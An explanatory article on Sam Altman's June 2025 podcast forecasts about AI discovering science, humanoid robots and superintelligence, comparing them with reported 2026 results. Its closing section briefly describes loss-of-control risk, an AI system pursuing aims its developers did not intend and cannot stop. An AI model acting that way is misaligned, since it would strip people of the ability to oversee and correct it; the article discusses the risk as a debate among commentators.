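# Sam Altman on the Uncapped podcast (June 2025): AI science, humanoid robots and Meta's $100 million offers

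## The interview, and where the dates 2026 and 2027 come from

On 17 June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a 37-minute interview on *Uncapped*, a podcast hosted by his younger brother Jack. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which then had more than 500 million weekly users. The interview is episode 13, also titled "Sam Altman on The Future of AI". Altman predicted that AI would discover new science. He also talked about humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body and can work in places built for people, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

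Jack Altman, Sam's brother, co-founded the software company Lattice, stepped down as its chief executive in December 2023 and then started a venture firm, Alt Capital. The Information noted in 2024 that he had already invested in startups such as Figma and Rippling. When the publication introduced him as "Sam Altman's younger brother", Sam objected on X that Jack had founded a unicorn (a startup worth over a billion dollars), was an accomplished investor, and was "terrible at all video games".

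The brothers begin with new science, the subject of the boldest prediction, and spend less than five minutes on it (0:48 to 5:40). They then discuss humanoid robots, turning to superintelligence at 8:27 and, at 21:51, to Meta and Scale AI, a training-data supplier in which Meta had just bought a large stake.

A relaxed conversation like this one can be useful because the guest thinks aloud and may say things about a competitor that a press office would have cut. But neither man had much reason to ask for evidence. Ed Zitron, a writer who has also given executives media training, made that complaint the following week in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. He argued that executives talk vaguely because no interviewer ever stops them to ask "wait, what does that mean?"

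Zitron's criticism is abusive, but the passages he prints from the episode partly support it. Altman mentions "anecdotal reports from biologists" who said a model had come up with a real idea, and in the exchange as printed Jack does not ask who they were or what the idea was. Zitron is less fair when he mocks the wording of another question, whether AI was then working only as a "copilot", an assistant to a human scientist. That question drew a useful concession from Altman, who said that nobody could tell ChatGPT to "figure out new physics" and expect it to work. A hostile interviewer might not have got more on that point. The recording is good evidence of what Altman was willing to predict in June 2025, but it does much less to show that he was right.

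### Reasoning models and o3

Altman based his prediction about science on a recent technical change. "I think we've cracked reasoning in the models," he told his brother, though he added that there was a long way to go. He was talking about reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

Language models produce text piece by piece, and the chat models of 2022 and 2023 mostly began their answer at once, so a mistake in the first line tended to carry through to the end. A reasoning model first generates working, in which it can try an approach, check it, drop it and try another. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and the training strengthens the kinds of working that led to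 correct answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, as a preview in September 2024. Its successor, o3, came out in April 2025, and Altman said in the episode that people had told him it was "like a good PHD". OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since.

These models were exciting for hard problems because a user could get a better answer by using more computing on a single question. Altman discussed this on 2 June, two weeks before the podcast, at the Snowflake Summit, the data company Snowflake's conference in San Francisco. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), he said that repeated attempts at a hard problem already gave much better answers, and that a business that used a thousand times more computing on every problem "would get some amazing results". He granted that no business had that much computing,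 and suggested trying it on the few problems that were hardest or most valuable. BigDATAwire's own view was that gains from training models had stalled in 2024 and that progress now came from inference, the computing a model does when it answers. Many people saw the field this way in mid-2025, which helps to explain why Altman emphasized reasoning so much.

### What Altman said on air about dates

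Reports of Altman's views from that month often give the years 2026 for AI that has new ideas and 2027 for robots. Neither year appears in the passages of the episode that Zitron prints. In those passages, Altman lists some nearer products, such as new social experiences and "virtual employees", and then says he thinks what will matter most "on that five to ten year timeframe" is that "AI will actually discover new science."

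The word "that" before "timeframe" suggests that the question had already set the period, in which case Jack chose the five to ten years and Altman merely accepted them. Altman says "I think" about what will be most impactful, but uses an unqualified "will" for the discovery itself. His claim about what will matter most over five to ten years also gives no date for the first discovery, which could come in the first year or the ninth.

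Zitron's passages cover only a few minutes of the 37-minute recording, so Altman may have named a year elsewhere in it. But the dates need not have come from the podcast, because he had published both a week earlier. On 10 June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, Altman (2025) wrote that 2025 had brought agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) that could do "real cognitive work". He wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and, more tentatively, that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real ...".

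A reader could easily forget whether the dates came from the essay or the interview, because the two came out seven days apart and share a good deal of material. In both, Altman talks about scientists who are up to three times more productive with AI, and uses the word "relativistic" for the idea that enormous change feels ordinary to the people living through it.

### The same forecast in May and early June

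Altman had been giving versions of this sequence for at least a month before the essay. In May he spoke at AI Ascent, the venture firm Sequoia Capital's event for founders. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), an audience member asks where most of the value will come from over the next twelve months. Altman began with infrastructure, smarter models and the work of fitting AI into society, then gave a forecast by year. He expected 2025 to be a year of agents doing work, especially coding. For 2026 he expected "AIs discovering new stuff", and he added that "maybe we have AIs make some very large scientific discoveries", or help humans to make them. In 2027, he guessed, robots would go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value". He called the whole forecast an "off the top of my head kind of guess".

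Altman's other remarks in the same session are a reason to believe that disclaimer. Asked about OpenAI's plans, he said the company took its research one or two steps at a time and was probably not yet even thinking about the products it would build the following year. He also said he had never seen people who described grand strategies that worked backwards from a distant goal "really massively succeed". So the three-year sequence was not an OpenAI roadmap, at least by his account of how the company plans. Sequoia's editors nonetheless advertised the talk as containing "surprisingly specific predictions".

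By the Snowflake Summit, Altman's forecast for 2026 had become much smaller. "I would bet next year," he said there, that "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways", agents would begin to help people discover new knowledge or would solve business problems that were "very non-trivial". An agent that solved a company's difficult supply-chain problem would therefore fulfil the forecast without adding anything to science. He said that agents at the time could automate repetitive mental work "at a kind of a low-level on a short time horizon". Cloud Wars reports that he also compared people who assign work to a group of agents and check the results with people who manage a team of fairly junior employees. He thought there would be "another big step change next year".

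Altman was more confident when he predicted less. At AI Ascent he put a "maybe" before discoveries that might be "very large". At Snowflake he was ready to bet, but on small things in limited cases. The essay's "likely" falls between the two, and it applies to "novel insights", a phrase he never defined. His robot forecast also became weaker. He first made the demanding prediction that robots would be a serious source of economic value in 2027, then predicted only that they would do tasks in the real world, which robots in car factories, for instance, had done for decades before 2025. Presumably he meant more general machines, but he did not write that.

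Altman's forecast is hard to check because "novel insights" is vague. The news article *Sam Altman thinks AI will have novel insights next year* (2025) discussed his essay alongside other companies' efforts. In May, Google had released a paper on AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that the company said had produced novel approaches to complex mathematical problems. FutureHouse, which is backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, claimed that its agent tool could already make a genuine scientific discovery. If "novel insights" is read loosely, other developers were already reporting in the spring of 2025 what Altman expected in 2026. His statement is a real forecast if it is read strictly, to mean that a system must find something important mostly by itself. He conceded on the podcast that AI was "copilot-like" for the moment, which suggests he meant something closer to the strict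 reading.

Reporters condensed these remarks, mostly by cutting the qualifications. BigDATAwire dropped "in some limited cases" and wrote in its headline that agents would "drive" scientific discovery within a year, though a photo caption in the same article gave the timeline as a couple of years. TechRadar's *Snowflake Summit 2025 live* (2025) put agents that discover new knowledge "one or two years away". Fortune (2025) kept the whole sentence, including "small ways", in a June article about AI and entry-level workers.

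A horizon of five to ten years need not contradict a forecast for 2026. At Snowflake, Altman separated two things that the shorter reports merged. He expected AI to help with new knowledge, in small ways, the following year. He said an AI agent that works as a scientist and can "go discover new science" would come "at some point", as agents took on longer and harder work, but he gave no date. The essay makes the same distinction. Besides the sentence about 2026, Altman wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He suggested that the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. Five to ten years from June 2025 is mid-2030 to mid-2035, so the podcast remark fits these later passages rather than the sentence about 2026.

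Altman kept adjusting his wording afterwards. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he had told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that in "another couple of years" it would become "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. He said he would be inclined to call that superintelligence. His timeline points to about 2027 for something much stronger than novel insights.

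The table gives the statements from May and June in the order in which he made them.

| Claim | Where Altman made it | Date he gave | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do real work, coding above all | AI Ascent, May 2025; Sequoia Capital transcript | 2025 | "I kind of think" |
| AI discovers "new stuff", possibly including very large discoveries | AI Ascent, May 2025; Sequoia Capital transcript | 2026 | "I would expect"; "maybe" for the large discoveries |
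| Robots become a serious source of economic value | AI Ascent, May 2025; Sequoia Capital transcript | 2027 | "I would guess" |
| Agents help to discover new knowledge, or solve hard business problems | Snowflake Summit, 2 June 2025; BigDATAwire report | 2026 | "I would bet"; "limited cases"; "small ways" |
| An AI agent works as a scientist and discovers new science | Snowflake Summit, 2 June 2025; BigDATAwire report | None | "at some point" |
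| Systems arrive that can figure out novel insights | The essay, 10 June 2025; Altman | 2026 | "will likely" |
| Robots arrive that can do tasks in the real world | The essay, 10 June 2025; Altman | 2027 | "may" |
| AI discovers new science | *Uncapped*, 17 June 2025; passages in Where's Your Ed At | Five to ten years | None on the discovery; "I think" on its being the most impactful change |

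## AI that discovers new science and speeds up AI research

Altman's boldest prediction was that AI will discover new science, the change he expected to matter most. He argued that models have "cracked reasoning", and said people had told him that o3 already works like a good PhD. He thought "we know what to do" about the rest.

Jack then asked whether reasoning would make science faster, produce new things, or both. Altman said that if a scientist is three times as productive with o3, "that's still a pretty big deal", even if AI is not doing science by itself. He then moved on to AI that can "autonomously do some science" and work out new physics, and gave astrophysics data as an example. That would be a comparatively easy place to start, because an AI system can search existing observations and needs no laboratory.

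Ed Zitron quotes much of this exchange in *Have you ever heard Sam Altman speak?*, in Where's Your Ed At, and finds no explanation in it. He calls the passage about reasoning complete nonsense and writes, "That's the entire answer!" The passage isn't nonsense, since its steps follow a recognisable order and each could turn out to be false. But Zitron is right that Altman explained very little, and his objection applies most strongly to "we know what to do". Answering hard questions is different from discovering something new, and Altman connects the two only by saying that OpenAI has a plan, which he doesn't describe.

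Zitron also wants citations for the claim that scientists work faster with AI and for the figure of three times. His case is good on the first, which Altman supported only with hearsay, but weaker on the second, because Altman said "if" on the podcast. In the essay a week earlier, though, Altman had written without the "if" that scientists already reported being "two or three times more productive", and he named none of them. These objections don't undermine the claim about cracked reasoning, because it was a technical claim that the performance of later models could confirm or refute.

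OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained part of the step missing from Altman's account in an early 2026 interview, which appears in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said OpenAI had used mathematics to guide its work because a problem can be as hard as anyone likes and still have a definite answer. Its models had gone from failing simple problems to solving competition problems and then to research, and he saw "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research". The next difficulty was handling problems that take a long time to solve. Someone with a year to solve even a precisely stated problem has to decide what to do on the first day, and that decision can't be checked against an answer key. Pachocki expected models to learn to judge their own partial progress. His account, unlike Altman's, includes a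 point where progress could fail. If models never learn that judgement, they may stay good only at problems whose answers are easy to check.

### Helping, solving and choosing

"Discover" can mean several different things. An AI system can help a scientist by finding papers or suggesting an approach that the scientist then develops. It can produce a new result on a question that somebody gives it. Or it can decide which questions are worth asking and answer them. The biologists Altman mentioned on the podcast were describing the first kind, help. By his account, they said the model had made a leap, but "I had to develop it".

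Many people use AI for this kind of help. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT users a week who focused on advanced science and mathematics, and 8.4 million messages a week on those subjects. The users include students and engineers as well as researchers. The figures show that they find the models useful, but do not measure how many discoveries followed.

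In October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that with GPT-5 "you see a glimmer of AI doing new science", though he called the examples "very tiny things". He said in the interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that there was a chance GPT-6 "can really do it". eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls that some OpenAI researchers faced a backlash that month for advertising mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, and that Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, deleted a post about them. The model had found the solutions in existing papers, which is helpful but isn't discovery.

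*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner and colleagues, February 2026) is a better example. It showed that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can happen under conditions where physicists had expected it not to. The researchers chose the question and worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 then simplified their expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours finding a proof.

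In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek, it was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. That makes the result good evidence for Altman's claim about reasoning. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, the model that OpenAI later released under the GPT-6 name. OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

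On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. That rate is more informative than the number of papers because it shows how often the model failed. Constantin also reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

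OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Three in 722 is a very low rate, though a day is not long to look for mistakes. Many but not all of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A week before the release, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies had asked the companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. According to Constantin, the group feared a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else.

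Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. In this problem, the task is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, any method that always works needs exponential time, at least 2 raised to some fixed fraction of the number of variables, *n*. The new algorithms need only 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis, and those results have lost that support. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

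That shows remarkable autonomy in finding an answer. It is weaker evidence that a model can choose an important question, because 3-SAT is one of the most studied problems in computer science and recognising its importance takes no independent judgement.

In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, all the zeros that matter, the points where the function equals zero, lie on one vertical line. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, AI agents that worked on parts of the task. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least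 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

After the first prompt, Sumner mostly offered encouragement ("believe in yourself"). Claude decided which existing results to combine, and its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. A person had picked the famous problem, and Claude found a related one that it could solve. This was a modest choice, but human researchers also make progress this way.

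People made more of the choices in other famous results of 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude in July, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked another mathematician for suggesting it. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach it used. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told The Washington Post (2026) in June that a problem he worked on was part of a wider programme, and that "these models don't have broader agendas". Results since then have made the models look far stronger, but haven't really shown that they have such agendas.

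### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

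This is the greatest of the 2026 results, but it is a weaker example of AI working alone than most of the October papers, so a result's importance is a poor guide to how independently the AI worked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts those mostly single-prompt results with the months of repeated, expert-guided work behind this one. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge, by his own account, began with an easier version of the mathematics and then steered Claude towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work.

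If new science means knowledge that nobody had before, the theorem qualifies, but most of the understanding is still to come. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Many of them wanted a proof for the new mathematics it would require, as Terence Tao explained in a March interview quoted in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres.

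Even so, the speed surprised almost everyone. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. The problem is one of the famous Millennium problems, and expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of those then unsolved by the end of 2026. Altman had spoken of five to ten years. If "discover" means producing an important new result on a question that a person has posed, AI was doing so within 17 months of the podcast.

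### Laboratory science

On the podcast, though, Altman talked about physics and biology, and mathematics suits AI unusually well. A model can try thousands of ideas without physical experiments, and a computer can check the result. Pachocki said that a model meant to cure cancer would have to learn about the real world, perhaps by running experiments. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

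In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the year's clearer laboratory results. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it proposed experiments, received the results and decided what to try next. After more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, it had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. GPT-5 had real freedom to choose the experiments, but people set the goal, and the team demonstrated the saving on only one protein. A cheaper recipe is also a much smaller advance than the theorems of the following autumn.

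OpenAI has far larger ambitions for the laboratory. Before a December 2025 event with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, it advertised its aim to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5". The uses it listed, such as generating hypotheses faster and analysing complex data, mostly involve helping scientists. They may be very valuable, but they are a long way from an AI system that discovers new physics on request.

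### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is a special case because faster progress there could speed up everything else. In the essay, Altman wrote that existing tools would help OpenAI build better AI systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. He immediately conceded that this was not the same as a system that rewrites its own code without people. The passages of the episode that Zitron prints contain nothing like the "larval version" phrase.

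A system that rewrote some of its own code did exist in June 2025. Fortune described an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI that looked for ways to improve its own performance at programming. Its improvements still worked when researchers replaced the language model or switched from Python to C++. But the agent improved only the program around the language model, and the model itself stayed as its developers had trained it. The loop Altman had in mind would require AI to help make better models.

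In autumn 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. About six months before the first deadline, Pachocki said the company was on track. OpenAI already used Codex, its coding agent, for most of its programming, and he thought "we have the pieces".

Pachocki used "intern" to mean a fairly limited system, one that could carry out a specific idea for improving a model or a request to run an evaluation differently. He did not expect any system that year to handle an order such as "Go solve alignment". He gave no score or list of tasks for judging whether OpenAI had reached the target, so there is no clear way to say whether it did. By autumn 2026 models could very probably do much of the work he described, though that is not the same as OpenAI having an automated intern in daily use.

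The best evidence comes from a test of choosing experiments, a harder skill than an intern needs, and concerns a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't decide the outcome. Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

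This is impressive, because people might have expected to keep choosing experiments themselves for longer. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured computing, not months of work, and the model did not choose the eight tasks, so the result does not mean that AI research now goes 2.3 times as fast. Choosing experiments well also helps a laboratory less if it has to wait for a long training run than if it can run hundreds of small tests.

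Self-improvement should eventually appear in the models themselves, and in November 2026 there was a sign of it. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any later training. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data, would suggest a slowdown.

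The timing fits Altman's impression. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), the Stripe chief executive joked that the singularity had begun on 1 January, and Altman replied, "It does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff." But he had already written in the essay, in June 2025, that the takeoff had started, so his feeling is weak evidence about the date. METR's figure is much better evidence that something changed in early 2026, but it doesn't show whether the cause was AI, since more computing, better data and ideas from human researchers could all have contributed. OpenAI wrote in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company didn't think the avalanche had begun.

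## Humanoid robots, and a society that superintelligence may barely change

In the episode, Altman suggested that daily life might look much the same if intelligence stayed inside computers, and that humanoid robots in the street would make the change visible. The streets did look the same the morning after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its checks, which is roughly what he had expected. He turned to robots straight after discussing science, where the time frame was five to ten years, so the most natural reading is that he meant the same period for robots.

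He had said something similar to Bloomberg a month earlier: "I don't think the world has really had the humanoid robots moment yet" (Loreto, 2025, *Sam Altman on humanoid robots*). He imagined people walking down a street and seeing "like seven robots that walk past you doing things or whatever", and thought it would "feel very sci-fi".

Both remarks are about what people notice. Someone can close ChatGPT, or never open it, but can't easily ignore a robot on the pavement. By Altman's own reasoning, though, people would presumably get used to the seven robots after a while, since he wrote in the essay that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". In the long run, robots matter more for the physical work they could do, such as pouring the concrete for a factory that software can design but not build.

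### A million robots that build the rest

Altman went much further in the essay, where he supposed that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots then run the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, and use it to build more robots, which can build chip factories and data centres. This is a physical counterpart to recursive self-improvement in software, though probably a slower one, because each new robot needs metal. Altman presented the scenario as a hypothetical and gave no date for it, but he wrote that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off".

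The loop depends on several steps that he didn't discuss, starting with making the first million robots. Tesla aimed to produce about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, and at that rate a million would take a century. It missed the target and had not shipped any robots to customers, according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, which cites Forbes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called Optimus the company's hardest product to scale because its components and supply chain are largely new. People would therefore have to build much of the supply chain before robots could take it over.

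The robots also have to be good at very different jobs. Some of these don't need a humanoid. A self-driving lorry, for example, doesn't need a robot in the driver's seat. The argument for the human shape is that one design could use the tools, vehicles and factories that people already have. That would avoid replacing them, but only if the same robot can learn to do mining, refining and assembly, and can repair other robots.

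Each robot also has to do more work than it takes to build its replacement. Suppose a robot lasts three years, and making one takes two robot-years of work across the whole chain, from the mine to the final test. A million robots that did nothing else would build 1.5 million successors, and the population would grow. If making a robot took four robot-years, the same million would build only 750,000, and the population would shrink unless people kept adding robots. These numbers are invented, but Altman's claim can hold only if the real ones allow the population to grow and leave enough labour for the chip factories and data centres.

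Besides labour, a chip plant also needs highly specialised machines, a great deal of electricity and permission to build, and the slowest of these to obtain limits how fast production can grow. If robots could make every part of a robot except its chips, the number of robots could grow only as fast as people produced chips. Altman may still be right that a working loop would change the rate of progress enormously, but making the first million robots may not be the hardest step.

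His later remarks suggest that he takes the hardware seriously. On a podcast with his co-founder Greg Brockman, Altman said OpenAI would go as far as making its own actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, according to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. He has also talked about factories of robots that can switch to making whatever people need. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* argues that the bottleneck for that plan is now movement rather than intelligence. But Altman sees the robot's brain as the central challenge, according to Humanoid.guide. Tesla's difficulties support the newsletter's view, and the test results below partly support Altman's.

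OpenAI had no humanoid of its own when he made these forecasts. It had invested in the robot maker Figure in 2024, but Figure ended their collaboration in February 2025. In August 2026 Altman told TIME that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots, and that everyone should eventually have a personal one. Mossalgue points out in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* that he announced neither a product nor a release date. She also found an OpenAI job advertisement for someone to manage facilities that collect robot training data. Collecting this data is an early stage of the work because somebody usually has to record a robot's movements first, whereas a language model can learn from text that already exists.

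### What counts as a task in the real world

In the essay, Altman wrote that robots "may" do tasks in the real world in 2027. Whether that forecast comes true depends mostly on what counts as a task. He must have meant more than a demonstration, because humanoid robots had already taken part in a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, before he made the forecast.

A trial at Mercedes-Benz is much better evidence. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, a type of AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company had tested it with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American firm Apptronik, on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in a sorting container.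 Another model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

The trial used real parts on real lines, but it was a proof of concept. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. A score of 96% from 50 attempts would be far weaker evidence than the same score from 50,000. It also matters what counted as one attempt. If it was a single bracket and a car needs ten, the robot would get all ten right on only about two cars in three. An engineer can correct the mistakes during a pilot, but a factory can't pay an engineer to stand next to every robot.

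Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few more weeks of training had considerably improved the robots' performance, and that it dropped only slightly when they moved to the real Mercedes lines (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Cardenas sells the robots, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right, the small drop is as encouraging as the 96%, because a robot that works only in the laboratory where it was trained is of little use.

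Outside the factory the results were less even, though progress was very fast. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, up from zero for the earlier model, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from zero.

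Paid routine work is a harder test than any of these. Mossalgue suggests asking which jobs a robot completes, how often a person has to intervene and how much useful work it does between interruptions. The Mercedes figure is only a partial answer to the first question. Sales figures wouldn't show how often people intervene or how much useful work the robots do, even for companies ahead of Tesla. Unitree in China, for example, sells humanoids, but a customer may buy one for research or for show.

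Altman's forecast came true a few weeks before 2027 began if a pilot on a working production line counts as a real-world task. If he meant robots that are worth their cost in daily use, he has until the end of 2027, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it. His stronger forecast from May 2025, that robots would be a serious source of economic value in 2027, looks much less likely because they would have to go from pilots to widespread commercial use in a single year.

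### Ordinary life with superintelligence

Altman was less sure about superintelligence, and told his brother he was confused about what society would look like once it existed. His confusion is reasonable and he deserves credit for admitting it, but it is uncomfortable to hear from someone whose company is trying to build superintelligence.

He expected continuity mainly because he thought people were wired to care about other people. He wrote in the essay that this gives them an important long-term advantage over AI, because "we don't care very much about machines". Chess partly supports him, since people still prefer to watch humans play each other even though computers have been far stronger than the best humans for many years. The same may be true of actors, teachers, priests and nurses, but it is not true of the worker who puts the metal brackets in the container. His argument is a reason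 to expect some human work to survive, but it gives little indication of how many people could make a living from it.

Altman expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but thought the world would be getting so much richer that it could consider policies it had never been able to before, though he didn't name any. He also imagined a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would look at modern work and conclude that many people have "fake jobs". The people who do those jobs find them important, and he hoped the same would be true of jobs in the distant future. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people will run out of things to want, but the farmer's descendants found new work because machines couldn't do it. Superintelligence, by definition, could do nearly all of the new intellectual work too, and capable robots could do much of the rest.

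So "barely change" applies only to private life. In the essay, Altman wrote that in the 2030s people would still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that people did all this three thousand years ago, so the prediction amounts to little more than that people will still be alive. Altman wrote in the next paragraph that the decade would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". This is compatible with his earlier prediction because it is about what the world can produce.

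In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason why society might change slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which it affects the world. An employer has to reorganise the work before a better model makes much difference, and a regulator or a court may take years to decide what it will allow. Altman thinks life feels normal because society "adapts quickly", so people have already absorbed the change, whereas on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, much of the change hasn't happened yet. Their explanation fits the robots better, since a factory can't adopt a humanoid just by getting used to it, but also has to work out who is responsible when the robot drops something.

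If institutions set the pace of change, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, there is time to strengthen those institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor make society's resilience central to the policies they recommend, while Altman treats it more as something society already has.

### The dangers, and who stays in control

Altman named dangers in the episode, among them biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Either could change society very abruptly, which makes them important exceptions to the picture of a world that looks much the same. These are mainly dangers of misuse, where AI makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm. Robots would extend the problem to physical objects. Google DeepMind released its new robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, along with a test made of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. A different model, the general Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5%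 of them, as 凤凰网 reports, against 82% for an earlier robotics model.

Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues something its developers didn't intend and is capable enough that they can't stop it. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the essay is that, by using the word "gentle", Altman ignores this possibility. Altman argues that people can adapt to almost anything, citing a history in which they built better tools and found new things to do with them. Mowshowitz answers that superintelligence would not be another tool. People would no longer be the most capable agents, and they could not adapt to competition from something sufficiently more capable, any more than they can adapt to being killed. If he is right, the industrial revolution is a poor guide, because steam engines had no aims of their own.

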